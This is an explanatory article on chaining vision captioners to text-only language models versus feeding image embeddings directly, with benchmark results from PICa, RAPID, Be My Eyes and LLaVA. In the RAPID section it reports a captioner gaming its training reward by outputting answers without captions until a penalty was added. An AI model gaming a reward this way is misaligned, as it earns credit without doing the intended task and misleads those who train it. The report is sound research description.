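# Chaining a vision model to a text-only language model: what captions lose compared with image embeddings

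## What does it mean to chain a vision model to a text-only language model?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. Some of these models accept only text as input. To use a text-only model with a photograph, a developer can have a vision model write a description of the photograph, then pass that description to the language model. The two models form a chain, and the language model never receives the photograph itself. The alternative is a multimodal model (also called a vision-language model), which developers train to take both images and text as direct input.

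Researchers have built chains since at least 2022, when Socratic Models appeared. More recent systems such as Be My Eyes follow the same idea, and companies sell chains as products. For many pictures and questions, a chain gives the same answer as a model that receives image embeddings, but the answers differ when the question depends on a detail that the description left out.

### Tokens, embeddings and the input sequence

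Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens. Each token is a common word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. "A red mug on a counter" is about six tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of typically several thousand numbers learned in training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so the embedding for "mug" is closer to the one for "cup" than to the one for "Tuesday".

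These embeddings, in order, are the model's input sequence. Each layer mixes information between positions, so that "red" comes to modify "mug". The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again.

The layers after the lookup table all operate on lists of numbers, which don't have to come from words. Multimodal models depend on this. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into embeddings. It usually cuts the image into small square patches, converts each patch's pixel values into a list of numbers, and then mixes information between patches over many layers, so that the output for a patch of red glaze also reflects the handle next to it.

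The encoder can be tiny compared with the language model it feeds. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as Cheng reports in *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality*. According to NVIDIA, its vision encoder has 401 million, about one seven-thousandth of the total.

### One photograph, two routes

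Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a kitchen counter with a red mug on it. The mug is full to the brim with coffee, and the person asks whether there is room for milk.

In a caption pipeline, a vision model (the captioner) describes an image in text, and a language model (the reader) works from that text with no other access to the image. Suppose a photograph shows a full mug of coffee, and a user asks how much coffee is in the mug. If the captioner writes "a red mug on a counter", the reader's input sequence holds the embeddings for those six words and for the question, but nothing about how full the mug is. The reader can guess from what mugs are usually like, reply that it cannot tell, or ask for another description if the system allows that. The caption contains no error, and most people would accept it as a fair description of the photograph, but it omits the detail needed to answer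 the question.

The direct route passes the photograph to the language model without a written description. The encoder turns the photograph into embeddings, a connector (a few trained layers) maps them into the form that the language model takes as input, and they go into the sequence next to the words of the question. The Chinese developer DeepSeek bills each image sent to its experimental vision model as up to 384 tokens, about as many as a page of prose. That figure measures how much of the sequence the image takes up, not how much information it carries. Some of the image's positions in the sequence correspond to the rim of the mug, and the model can use them while it processes the word "milk". It may still get the answer wrong, because the encoder blurred the rim or because training never taught the model to use that detail.

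*A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) calls the chain "delegated perception" and divides the direct route into late fusion and early fusion. In late fusion, a separate encoder processes the image and a trained projection carries the result into the language model. In early fusion, a single network trained on both images and text processes them together from the start. For the photograph of the mug, this division matters less than the fact that neither method requires anyone to decide in advance what to write about the coffee.

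That decision is easier when the captioner is given the question. "A red mug on a counter" is a question-blind caption, written before anyone asked about milk. Given the question, the same captioner might well have produced a question-aware caption that answers it, such as "a red mug filled to the brim". The omission in the first caption therefore doesn't show that words can't describe a full mug.

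A wrong answer about the milk could also come from the language model misusing a correct caption. The captioner might report that the mug is full, and the language model might still answer that there is room. If the system controls a robot that pours the milk, the first mistake also changes the scene. The milk spills, the next caption may not mention the wet counter, and the plan becomes less accurate with every step. Someone who looks only at the final score cannot tell which of these failures occurred.

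### Why developers build chains

The most obvious reason to chain the two models is that the strongest reasoning model available to a developer may not accept images. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) says in its documentation that *GLM-5.3* "currently supports text-only inputs". The same page reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities in source code, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting such flaws, GLM-5.3 scored well below both, with 54.4% against 78.0% and 76.5%. A developer who wants to use GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities but also has screenshots needs something else to read them.

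A language model can instead be trained to take images, but this takes a lot of resources. Researchers at Chinese model developers told Cheng that images compete with text, code and mathematics for the same parameters. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2.5 documents the effect. When visual data entered in the middle or late stages of training, the model's text abilities dropped at first and only gradually recovered. Moonshot AI got better results by mixing in a low proportion of images early, but that requires planning for vision from the beginning. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, puts the additional training that turned the text-only K2 into K2.5 at roughly 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. One of the researchers told Cheng that the resources for a unified model "will definitely amount to more than one plus one". A chain avoids the extra training and the loss of text abilities because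 neither model's parameters change.

People can also read what passes between the two models. Zilliz, a database company, recommends running optical character recognition (OCR, software that transcribes the lettering in an image) on customers' screenshots, then arranging the extracted text into fields and passing those to GLM-5. It recommends this partly because the developer can then log exactly what text the model received. This is a vendor's advice and not a measurement, but the advantage is real, since nobody can read 384 embeddings. However, the log also lacks any detail the caption left out. If the assistant tells the coffee drinker to go ahead and pour, the log will contain "a red mug on a counter" and an answer that looks reasonable, so anyone investigating the spill will need the photograph to see what went wrong.

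### What a chain gives up

One researcher described the arrangement to Cheng this way: "One LLM is 'blind,' while a smaller sidekick downstream can see clearly." The complaint is that too little information passes between the two models. Another researcher said he often prefers to upload a screenshot. Text might achieve the same result, but describing the visual relationships would take up a lot of the model's input.

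Mokaria and colleagues also write that delegated perception offers modularity and specialisation but loses information when images are translated into text. For that loss, they cite studies of captioners that mention objects absent from the picture, which is a different fault. A chain can have both faults. The captioner might add a spoon that isn't on the kitchen counter, which gives the language model something false to reason from, or leave out the coffee, which gives it too little.

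The drawbacks of a chain add up when a system has to look repeatedly. An agent (a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results) may change a web page, inspect it and change it again dozens of times. In a chain, the vision model has to write a new description for every inspection, and the language model has to interpret it. A multimodal model takes the new screenshot directly. It also has an advantage in training, because developers can reward it for whole episodes in which it produces a page, looks at the result and corrects it.

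Cheng describes one small test of this kind of work. The developers of Puter, a browser-based platform, put five visual discrepancies into a website and gave Kimi K3 screenshots of the intended and altered pages. The model found all five and reported no false ones, which is good evidence that direct image input can work for this task. The test doesn't show that a chain would fail, because it used only five discrepancies and Cheng doesn't mention anyone trying a chain on the same pages.

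Cheng criticises chains but considers a well-tuned one sufficient for many routine tasks. Cheng adds that when a task only requires reading a few fields off a form, OCR or a small specialised model may be more cost-effective than repeatedly sending the whole image through a very large model.

### A chain in current use: Z.ai's vision server

Z.ai sells a subscription for programmers who use its models inside coding agents. One of these models, GLM-5.3, takes only text, so the company supplies a separate program that analyzes images for the agent. The agent calls this program through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets language models use outside tools.

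In the procedure described in the *Vision MCP Server* documentation, a programmer saves an image in a local folder and mentions its file name in a request. The agent calls one of the server's tools, and the server has a vision model process the image and returns a text description. Pasting the image into the chat window does not work in most clients, because the client converts the image and sends it straight to the language model.

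The eight tools include one that turns a screenshot of an interface into code or a written specification. Others transcribe text, diagnose error messages, interpret technical diagrams, read charts, and compare two screenshots for differences, and the last two handle general images and short videos. Having separate tools makes the descriptions partly question-aware, because choosing the chart tool over the transcription tool indicates to the captioner what to look for, even before the reader asks about the particular chart. The comparison tool addresses the same task as Puter's test of Kimi K3, but by the other route.

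The server also shows another reason for chaining, which is that each model can be replaced separately. *Vision MCP Server* describes a version that uses GLM-4.6V as the captioner, but Z.ai has since switched to GLM-5.3-Flash. The eight tools kept their names and functions, users only had to update a package, and nobody had to retrain the text-only model.

### Which leading models still accept only text

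In the weeks after Kimi K3's release, Cheng wrote that the latest general-purpose models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent were still primarily text-based. All three companies have since added vision.

DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on 9 September. vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, describes how it routes image tokens and text tokens separately within the network. Tencent's Hy4 had no vision when Willison wrote about the preview version at the end of August in *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026). TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the full Hy4 followed on 4 November, with what Tencent described as visual understanding for the first time. Tencent released the weights (the trained parameters) on 20 November, which lets anyone download and run the model.

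Z.ai was last, with its new flagship, GLM-5.4. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that the model had reached subscribers by 23 November with visual understanding included. The weights were still to be released that day, according to Faisal's *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* (2026). Yicai's *GLM-5.4正式上线火山方舟* (2026) reported on 2 December that ByteDance's cloud service had begun offering the model to developers.

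GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a text-only model near the top of Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which ranks large models with downloadable weights on an index of general capability. It scores 323 points, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro with 341, Hy4 with 327 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 324. Hy4 and V4.1 Flash accept images, and Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a model line that has accepted them since January.

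GLM-5.3-Flash, the captioner in Z.ai's own chain, is a general-purpose multimodal model. It scores 319 points on the same list, only four fewer than the language model that reads its captions. A single index can hide large differences on particular tasks, and four points may matter a lot to someone who needs the best coding ability available. But a developer choosing among open models in December 2026 can get vision and strong reasoning in one model, so needing both is no longer much of a reason to build a chain. The case for a chain now depends more on being able to swap its parts, inspect the text passed between them, and keep using existing language models without retraining them.

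### Text about pixels, and text that was already there

A text-only model can sometimes handle what looks like a visual task without a captioner. AutoWebGLM, WebAgent and AutoDroid, three agents in the survey by Mokaria and colleagues, operate websites or phone apps from simplified HTML or XML, the structured text that describes what appears on the screen. No vision model is needed to produce this text because it comes from the page's or app's code, where a programmer has already written the label on a button, for example.

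A captioning model, by contrast, starts from pixels. It has to recognise what they show and then choose what to mention, and it can make mistakes at either step. Structured text has gaps too, since it may not reveal that one element covers another on the finished page, but those gaps come from how the page works rather than from a captioner's choices.

Zilliz advises developers to extract a PDF's text directly where they can and to fall back on OCR for scanned pages. The language model may receive identical words either way, but directly extracted text comes from the file itself, while OCR has to recognise the shapes of letters and may misread some.

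Researchers blur the same distinction when they give a reader text from a dataset's own records instead of a captioner's output. A simulated kitchen, for instance, might store the mug's colour, position and fill level as data, and a program could turn those records into a sentence that always includes how full the mug is. Such text is a reference description. A reader that does well with it can reason about a full mug when the text says the mug is full. This result doesn't show whether a captioner would have mentioned the coffee, just as a web agent's success with HTML doesn't show whether a captioner would have included the details the agent needed.

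## How are caption pipelines built, and how do they score against multimodal models?

Caption pipelines differ mainly in how much the language model can influence what the captioner writes. The simplest ones use a single caption written without access to the question. Others give the captioner the question, let the language model propose things to look for, or have the two models exchange messages. The measured gains from this steering are modest. The captioner's visual accuracy and the language model's reasoning ability have generally affected scores more.

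### One caption, written before the question

*An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2021) describes PICa, one of the first caption pipelines built around a large language model. PICa used a captioning model, VinVL, to describe each photograph in a sentence for GPT-3, a text-only model. The prompt to GPT-3 began with a short instruction and up to 16 solved examples, each with a caption, a question and an answer, and ended with the new caption and question. Given the caption "People are standing in a parking lot with some umbrellas as it snows" and a question about the warmest temperature at which such weather can happen, GPT-3 answered "32 degrees".

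Yang and colleagues tested PICa on OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that need knowledge the photograph doesn't contain. PICa scored 48.0%. The best earlier system scored 39.4%, although it took image features directly and had trained on the whole OK-VQA training set. Frozen, which fed image embeddings into a language model, scored 12.6%. The gap between PICa and Frozen isn't a fair comparison of captions and embeddings, because PICa's language model, GPT-3, had 25 times as many parameters as Frozen's, and OK-VQA scores depend on knowledge.

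PICa reached its 48.0% by adding a list of tags to each caption, choosing solved examples that resembled the new question, and keeping the most probable of five answers. With one prompt, random examples and the caption alone, it scored 42.0%, which still beat the earlier systems.

Yang and colleagues also varied the description. In the plain setup, GPT-3 scored 24.2% with no description and 42.1% with a human-written caption, almost exactly its score with VinVL's caption. Joining five people's captions raised the score to 48.0%, presumably because each person mentioned something the others had left out. If so, the main problem was how little a single sentence covers, and replacing VinVL with a more accurate single-sentence captioner wouldn't have helped much.

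On VQAv2, a benchmark about what is visible in the picture, PICa scored 56.1%, far below the 73.8% scored by Oscar, a model that takes image features and had trained on the task. Using five human captions raised PICa's score only to 59.7%. Yang and colleagues also quote figures for people, who answered 40.8% of questions correctly without any description, 57.5% with captions and 83.3% with the image. The conditions probably weren't identical, but PICa did about as well from captions as people did, which suggests that most of its errors came from information the captions left out.

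Some of PICa's correct answers were guesses. GPT-3 correctly said a bedroom's walls were white, although the caption didn't give their colour. It also said a snowboarder's jacket was black when the caption didn't mention the jacket, but the jacket was red. Because lucky guesses count as correct, benchmark scores overstate how much the captions conveyed.

Researchers still build pipelines this way. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, a much newer text-only model from OpenAI, to answer VQAv2 questions from captions. Unusually, its captioning system can learn from as few as 10 matched pairs of images and texts. In its caption for a test photograph of a frog, the system named a different animal, an error no reader could have corrected from the caption alone.

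Some tools for programmers also process images without the user's question. *mcp-glm-ocr*, a free alternative to the vision server that Z.ai sells, has a transcription tool whose only input is an image, so the vision model receives no information about why the programmer needs the text. The package's page advertises "full vision capabilities at zero cost" for text-only clients, which is hard to reconcile with PICa's results on VQAv2.

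A captioner can learn to write more useful descriptions without seeing the question. *CapRL* (2025) trains one by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. The captioner describes an image, and a language model without access to the image uses the description to answer multiple-choice questions, such as what colour a frisbee is. The captioner is rewarded according to the language model's accuracy. *CapRL* filters out questions that don't require the image, because the language model could answer them without help from the caption. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video and reports better results than earlier methods that relied on subjective judgments of caption quality. Training this way pushes the captioner to cover what people tend to ask about, but it still writes each caption without information about what a particular user wants.

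### Telling the captioner the question

The obvious fix is to give the captioner the question. *GeReA* (2024) describes several successors to PICa that develop this idea. PnP-VQA produced captions relevant to the question and passed them to a language model without training either part. Prophet included candidate answers along with the examples in GPT-3's prompt.

Asking a captioner for a question-aware caption can lower scores. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of captioner output. The captioner was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model from Alibaba, and its output went to text-only models of similar size. Averaged over seven benchmarks of mathematical, scientific and logical reasoning, ordinary captions scored higher than question-aware ones. Gou and colleagues attribute this to the captioner's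 training, which included a lot of ordinary captioning but little question-aware captioning.

The best output in that comparison combined an ordinary caption with a tentative solution, in which the captioner attempts the problem. The language model then has a description to reason from and an answer to check. Gou and colleagues' system, RAPID, instead combines a question-aware caption with a tentative solution, because this combination performed best after they trained the captioner.

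RAPID's training rewards the captioner when the reader succeeds. For each image and question, the captioner writes four descriptions. The reader tries to answer the question from each of them, and a description earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for description $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma(R)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. Training makes descriptions like $i$ more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. If all four descriptions succeed or all four fail, the comparison gives the captioner no training signal.

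The captioner soon began passing on a solution to the problem instead of a description, which earned the reward without improving its captions. Gou and colleagues then subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever a correct answer came from text that contained no caption. This small penalty kept the share of outputs with a caption above 95% for the first 150 training steps, whereas the share fell rapidly without it.

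After training, question-aware captions averaged 53.2% on the seven benchmarks and ordinary captions averaged 51.1%, with a tentative solution attached in both cases. Before training, ordinary captions had ranked higher.

The exact size of that difference is less certain, because Gou and colleagues used average scores on the same seven benchmarks to choose which version of the trained captioner to report.

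The stages of RAPID show where the improvement came from:

| Stage | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers from the image | 42.0 |
| Its text goes to Qwen3-8B, with no training | 47.5 |
| Training on tentative solutions | 50.5 |
| Training on captions | 52.2 |
| Penalty for leaving out the caption | 53.2 |

About half of the total gain came from passing the text to a better reasoner, before any training, but this gain varied widely between benchmarks. On MathVision, which draws on mathematics competitions, the score rose from 25.8% to 40.4%. On MathVista, which has more charts and diagrams, it fell slightly, from 70.3% to 70.0%. When Gou and colleagues repeated this step with a different captioner, InternVL3-8B, the MathVista score fell from 73.6% to 71.3%. A chain seems to help when the captioner describes the image well enough but can't work out the answer, and to lower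 scores slightly when the main difficulty is reading the image.

Larger models fit this pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gained 9.2 points on MathVision when chained to Qwen3-8B, but it gained nothing on MathVista and lost 1.2 points on MMMU, a multi-subject benchmark of college-level questions. The best chain joined the 72-billion-parameter version to gpt-oss-120b and averaged 58.0%, against 52.8% for the same vision model alone and 53.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training the 7-billion-parameter captioner cost about $250 in rented computing. The captioner kept its advantage when paired with language models that weren't used in its training.

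A stronger reader doesn't always train a better captioner, however. Gou and colleagues computed rewards with three readers of different ability, and the middle one produced the best captioner. They suspect the strongest could succeed with brief captions, so its rewards favored captions that left things out. The weakest encouraged overlong captions that included wrong solutions.

RAPID doesn't measure how much a caption conveys by itself, because the language model that reads it also gets the captioner's attempt at an answer. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, tested captions without an attempted answer. They had four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL write captions for ViRL39K, a set of about 39,000 mostly mathematical questions. The prompt included the question and instructions to focus on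 relevant details without answering. A text-only model with 8 billion parameters then tried to answer the question from the caption.

The reader scored 66.1% with captions from the 3-billion-parameter model, 70.4% with the 7-billion one, 75.1% with the 32-billion one and 75.3% with the largest, at 72 billion. Using a larger captioner therefore raised the score by about nine points, nearly all of it between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The score may have levelled off because the 32-billion model's captions already contained everything this reader could use, or because the largest model was no better at interpreting these diagrams.

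Tu and colleagues conclude that high-quality captions can provide "sufficient semantic grounding for reasoning", but the test doesn't quite establish that captions can replace the image. It has no score for a comparable model that received the images, so 75.3% could be close to the best possible result or well short of it. It also has no score for the reader without captions, and some questions may be answerable from their wording alone.

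Tu and colleagues didn't go on to build a caption pipeline. They used the captions to train a multimodal model, adding a penalty that grows as the model's answers from the image diverge from its answers from the caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(o \mid i,q)\,\|\,\pi(o \mid c,q)\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi(o \mid i,q)$ is the probability the model gives to a response $o$ after receiving the image $i$ and the question $q$. The other term replaces the image with the caption $c$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on five mathematical benchmarks from 44.8% to 50.8%, while similar training without the captions raised it to 48.3%. The captions are used only during training, and the finished model takes just the image and the question. They are useful because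 51.3% of the original model's errors on MathVista, as classified by GPT-5, came from misreading the image.

### Lists of objects, and a language model that proposes what to look for

A question-aware captioner still determines which details are relevant. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) gave the language model more influence over that selection. Its vision model, CLIP, doesn't write text but scores how well an image matches a given piece of text, so the text has to be supplied first.

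To describe a photograph, the system starts with long lists of places and objects, and short lists of image types and numbers of people. CLIP scores every entry against the photograph. The best matches fill the gaps in a template, producing a prompt for GPT-3 stating roughly that the photograph was probably taken in one of three places and might contain certain objects. GPT-3 then writes 20 possible captions, and CLIP picks the best fit for the photograph.

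That last step checks the language model's suggestions against the image. In another example, using first-person video, CLIP identifies objects, the language model suggests sounds they might make, and an audio model picks the most likely sound. The language model then proposes activities for CLIP to rank. For the kitchen photograph, it could propose "a full mug" and "a half-empty mug" and have CLIP compare them. But CLIP can only choose among the candidates it receives, so the text will leave out the coffee unless a candidate mentions it.

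Zeng and colleagues measured the captions with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches the wording of human ones. On 100 images from the COCO dataset, their system scored 44.5, against 18.0 for ZeroCap, another method that needs no training on the dataset. Showing GPT-3 three sample captions raised their system's score to 76.3. ClipCap, which had trained on COCO's captions, scored 152.4. Their system probably trails ClipCap partly because it writes longer, more florid sentences than the people who captioned COCO.

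They also generated captions for images in articles, using a dataset called Concadia. The system scored 38.9, while the best earlier method, which had been trained on the dataset, scored 11.3. However, the language model did comparably well from the article's text alone, without the image. With a human description of the image instead of the vision model's, the score rose to 93.8, so a better description helped the language model considerably, as it did with PICa's five captions.

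For video, the system matched clips to their captions and ranked the right caption first 44.7% of the time, up from 40.3% for CLIP alone. The improvement came from adding speech transcripts. None of these three tests measures accuracy at answering questions about an image. Zeng and colleagues showed a language model answering questions such as "when did I last drink coffee?" from a written log of a video, but only as examples.

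They also passed a list of detected blocks and bowls to a language model that planned a simulated robot's moves. This was also a demonstration, and they reported no success rate.

Lists leave out how things look and how they are arranged. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their system often misses the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or the spatial relationships between objects. PICa's results give a rough idea of how much this lowers accuracy. GPT-3 scored 39.3% on OK-VQA with tags alone, 42.0% with a caption and 43.3% with both, so the tags added some objects that the caption had omitted but couldn't replace it.

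A list can include relations if a tool measures them. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) gives language models cues from visual tools instead of raw pixels, for tasks such as judging depth or matching points between two views. It reports large gains and new best results, even with models of 4 billion parameters. Those models are multimodal, however, so the results don't show how well a text-only model would use the same cues.

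### A dialogue between reader and captioner

Follow-up questions give the reader the most control. If a caption doesn't mention how full the mug is, the reader can ask. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Be My Eyes*, with a small multimodal model as the captioner (the "perceiver") and a large language model as the reader (the "reasoner").

At the start, only the perceiver has the image and the question. The reasoner first asks what the problem is and what the image shows. The perceiver describes both, and the reasoner either works towards an answer or asks for more detail. The exchange can last up to five turns, after which the perceiver gives the final answer based on the discussion. This differs slightly from a pure caption pipeline because the model that answers still has access to the image.

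Huang and colleagues found that small multimodal models sometimes strayed from the perceiver role or overlooked details when they hadn't been trained for it. They therefore used GPT-4o, a multimodal model that OpenAI released in 2024, to generate training conversations about computer-generated charts, diagrams and figures. GPT-4o wrote a question about each image and answered it while viewing the image, and the researchers treated that answer as correct. GPT-4o then played both roles in up to eight conversations per question, and the researchers kept one that reached the same answer.

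The training set excluded questions that GPT-4o could answer without the image and questions for which no conversation succeeded, which left 12,145 questions with their conversations. The perceiver trained on its own turns in these conversations, while the reasoner was not changed.

Huang and colleagues say the failed questions typically involved visual information too complex or abstract to convey in text. Those questions would best show the limits of a chain. The failure rate would also have been informative, because GPT-4o was on both sides of the conversation and its answer from the image was the standard. The description of the procedure gives only the number of questions kept.

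The main results use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the perceiver. MMMU Pro is a harder version of MMMU that leaves out questions that can be answered without the image. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| System | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with image | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4o, no image | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o, text from perceiver | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
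| GPT-4o, with image | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no image | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, text from perceiver | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise the last row. With a perceiver, DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, rises from 36.8% to 57.2% on MMMU Pro, slightly above the 56.7% that GPT-4o gets from the image. It also beats GPT-4o on both mathematical benchmarks and comes within a point of it on MMMU. With InternVL3-8B as the perceiver, DeepSeek-R1 beats GPT-4o on all four benchmarks.

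These wins show that a chain can be competitive, but not that text is as good as an image. DeepSeek-R1 is better at math than GPT-4o, and on MathVision it scores 42.6% without any image, which already beats GPT-4o with one. Huang and colleagues note that the natural comparison would be a multimodal version of DeepSeek-R1, which they couldn't train.

The GPT-4o rows come closer to a fair test, because they hold the reasoning model fixed and change how it gets the visual information. GPT-4o scored 3.7 points lower on MMMU with the perceiver's text than with the image, 6.8 lower on MMMU Pro and 3.6 lower on MathVision. The text recovered about 80% of what the image added on MMMU, 75% on MMMU Pro and just over half on MathVision.

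GPT-4o scored 2.7 points higher on MathVista with the perceiver's text (68.3%) than with the image (65.6%). After its training on charts and diagrams, the perceiver scored 67.7% by itself, so it had most of the chain's advantage on this benchmark without GPT-4o. Another possible reason for the difference is the modality gap, which means that models often reason less well from an image than from equivalent text.

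Even the three losses don't isolate the effect of turning images into words, because the perceiver is a much weaker vision model than GPT-4o. It may have misread details that GPT-4o would have seen, so a stronger perceiver might have closed some of the gap. A cleaner experiment would use GPT-4o as both perceiver and reasoner on the same benchmarks. CaptionQA, a benchmark built to measure what captions leave out, gets closer to this by comparing a model's answers from an image with answers from a caption of it.

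Huang and colleagues also tested how much the training and the dialogue contributed, with GPT-4o as the reasoner:

| Version | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiver without training | 62.7 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 30.6 |
| Single turn | 64.0 | 48.3 | 67.2 | 31.0 |
| Full system | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |

Training the perceiver added between 0.8 and 3.2 points. In the single-turn version, the perceiver receives the question and describes the image once, so its output is effectively a question-aware caption. Allowing follow-up questions over several turns gave a small but consistent gain of 0.6 to 1.8 points. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the reasoner gives the final answer in the single-turn version.

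This gain is surprisingly small, given that the reader can ask anything. Perhaps the first description usually covers what the reader needs. It's also possible that a perceiver that misreads a diagram once will misread it again when the reader asks about it, or that the reader can't identify what to ask. In the mug example, the question about milk makes the missing fact obvious, but with an unfamiliar diagram there may be no sign that the description leaves out an important line.

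Huang and colleagues' breakdown of MMMU Pro results gives some support to these explanations. It compares the chain with the perceiver alone and with GPT-4o using the image. On more than half of the questions, all three were right or all three were wrong. In the next largest group, the perceiver alone was wrong and the chain was right. In the third largest, GPT-4o was right and the chain was wrong, often because of errors in perception or communication.

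One of the successes was a botanical drawing of a plant that the perceiver alone classified as a grass because of its long, narrow leaves. In the chain, the perceiver described the leaves and flowers and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. The reasoner determined that grasses and sedges both fit the leaves, then correctly chose sedges because they often grow in wet places.

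The approach also worked on medical questions when Huang and colleagues used a perceiver that specialises in medical images. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoner, the chain scored 58.7% on the medical part of MMMU Pro, compared with 59.1% for GPT-4o given the images and 35.0% for the perceiver alone.

### Newer models and designs

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are old models as of December 2026, and these gaps may differ in size for newer ones. A stronger captioner would miss less, but a stronger multimodal model would also use the image better, so it isn't obvious which approach has improved more.

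Captions may be a poor fit for agents that have to remember images they saw earlier, the problem that *Latent Multimodal Memory Reasoning* (2026) addresses. If an agent stores a caption of each image, that caption is almost always question-blind, because the agent has to store it before it knows the question. Such captions would probably be enough for questions about the main objects in an image, but work less well for fine details or small changes between successive images.

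*PixelEyes* (2026) divides the work similarly, but its reasoning model is itself multimodal. That model calls a separate perception model to find something small or hidden in clutter. The perception model locates things at the level of pixels, whereas the reasoning model in earlier systems searched by cropping rectangles out of the image, which took more steps and filled its input with imprecise crops. PixelEyes separates the two jobs because models trained to locate objects precisely tend to get worse at answering general questions. As in a caption pipeline, developers can replace the perception model separately, but the reasoning model has to accept images.

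## How do image embeddings enter a language model, and what is lost on the way?

Using image embeddings avoids the need for a caption, but the language model still doesn't receive the photograph itself. Details can disappear when software shrinks the photograph, when the vision encoder processes it, and when the connector converts the encoder's output. Which details survive depends largely on the encoder's training objective.

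### From a photograph to 576 embeddings

LLaVA is the usual example because its design is simple. It connects an existing vision encoder, CLIP, to an existing language model, Vicuna, through a single trained layer (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, uses a slightly larger connector and higher-resolution images (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

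According to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), software first crops the image to a square and resizes it. For LLaVA-1.5, the square is 336 pixels on each side. A 4,000 × 3,000 phone photo of a kitchen counter would end up with less than 1% of its original pixel count. A mug 300 pixels wide would shrink to about 34 pixels, and the line between the coffee and the rim may be lost.

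The encoder cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. There are 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all, and each patch holds 588 colour values (14 × 14 × 3). CLIP outputs an embedding of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The 7-billion-parameter language model, however, takes embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so the connector has to convert them. In the original LLaVA, it does so with one matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

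Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ is the encoder, $Z_v$ holds the patch embeddings, and $W$ is a matrix of trained weights that multiplies each patch embedding in turn. LLaVA-1.5 uses two layers. Leaving out constant terms, the output for patch $i$ is

$$h_i = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. As *Imp* (2024) describes, the model then joins these outputs to the word embeddings of the prompt. If "Is there room for milk?" takes seven tokens, the image and the question together fill 583 positions:

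| Stage | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Resized photograph | 336 × 336 × 3 | 338,688 |
| Encoder output | 576 × 1,024 | 589,824 |
| Connector output | 576 × 4,096 | 2,359,296 |
| With a seven-token question | 583 × 4,096 | 2,387,968 |

After the resizing, LLaVA represents the photograph with more numbers at each stage, so it has room to record how full the mug is. But more numbers don't necessarily contain more information about the photograph, and there is no guarantee that any of those 2.4 million numbers reflects the coffee level.

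CLIP learned from batches of captioned images to give each image an embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. This training rewards features that help tell captions apart. If captions seldom mention how full a mug is, CLIP gets little reward for representing it.

LLaVA's training couldn't correct that, because CLIP's parameters stayed frozen throughout. A wrong answer about a mug never changed what CLIP encoded. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 images with captions. They then trained $W$ and the language model on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images.

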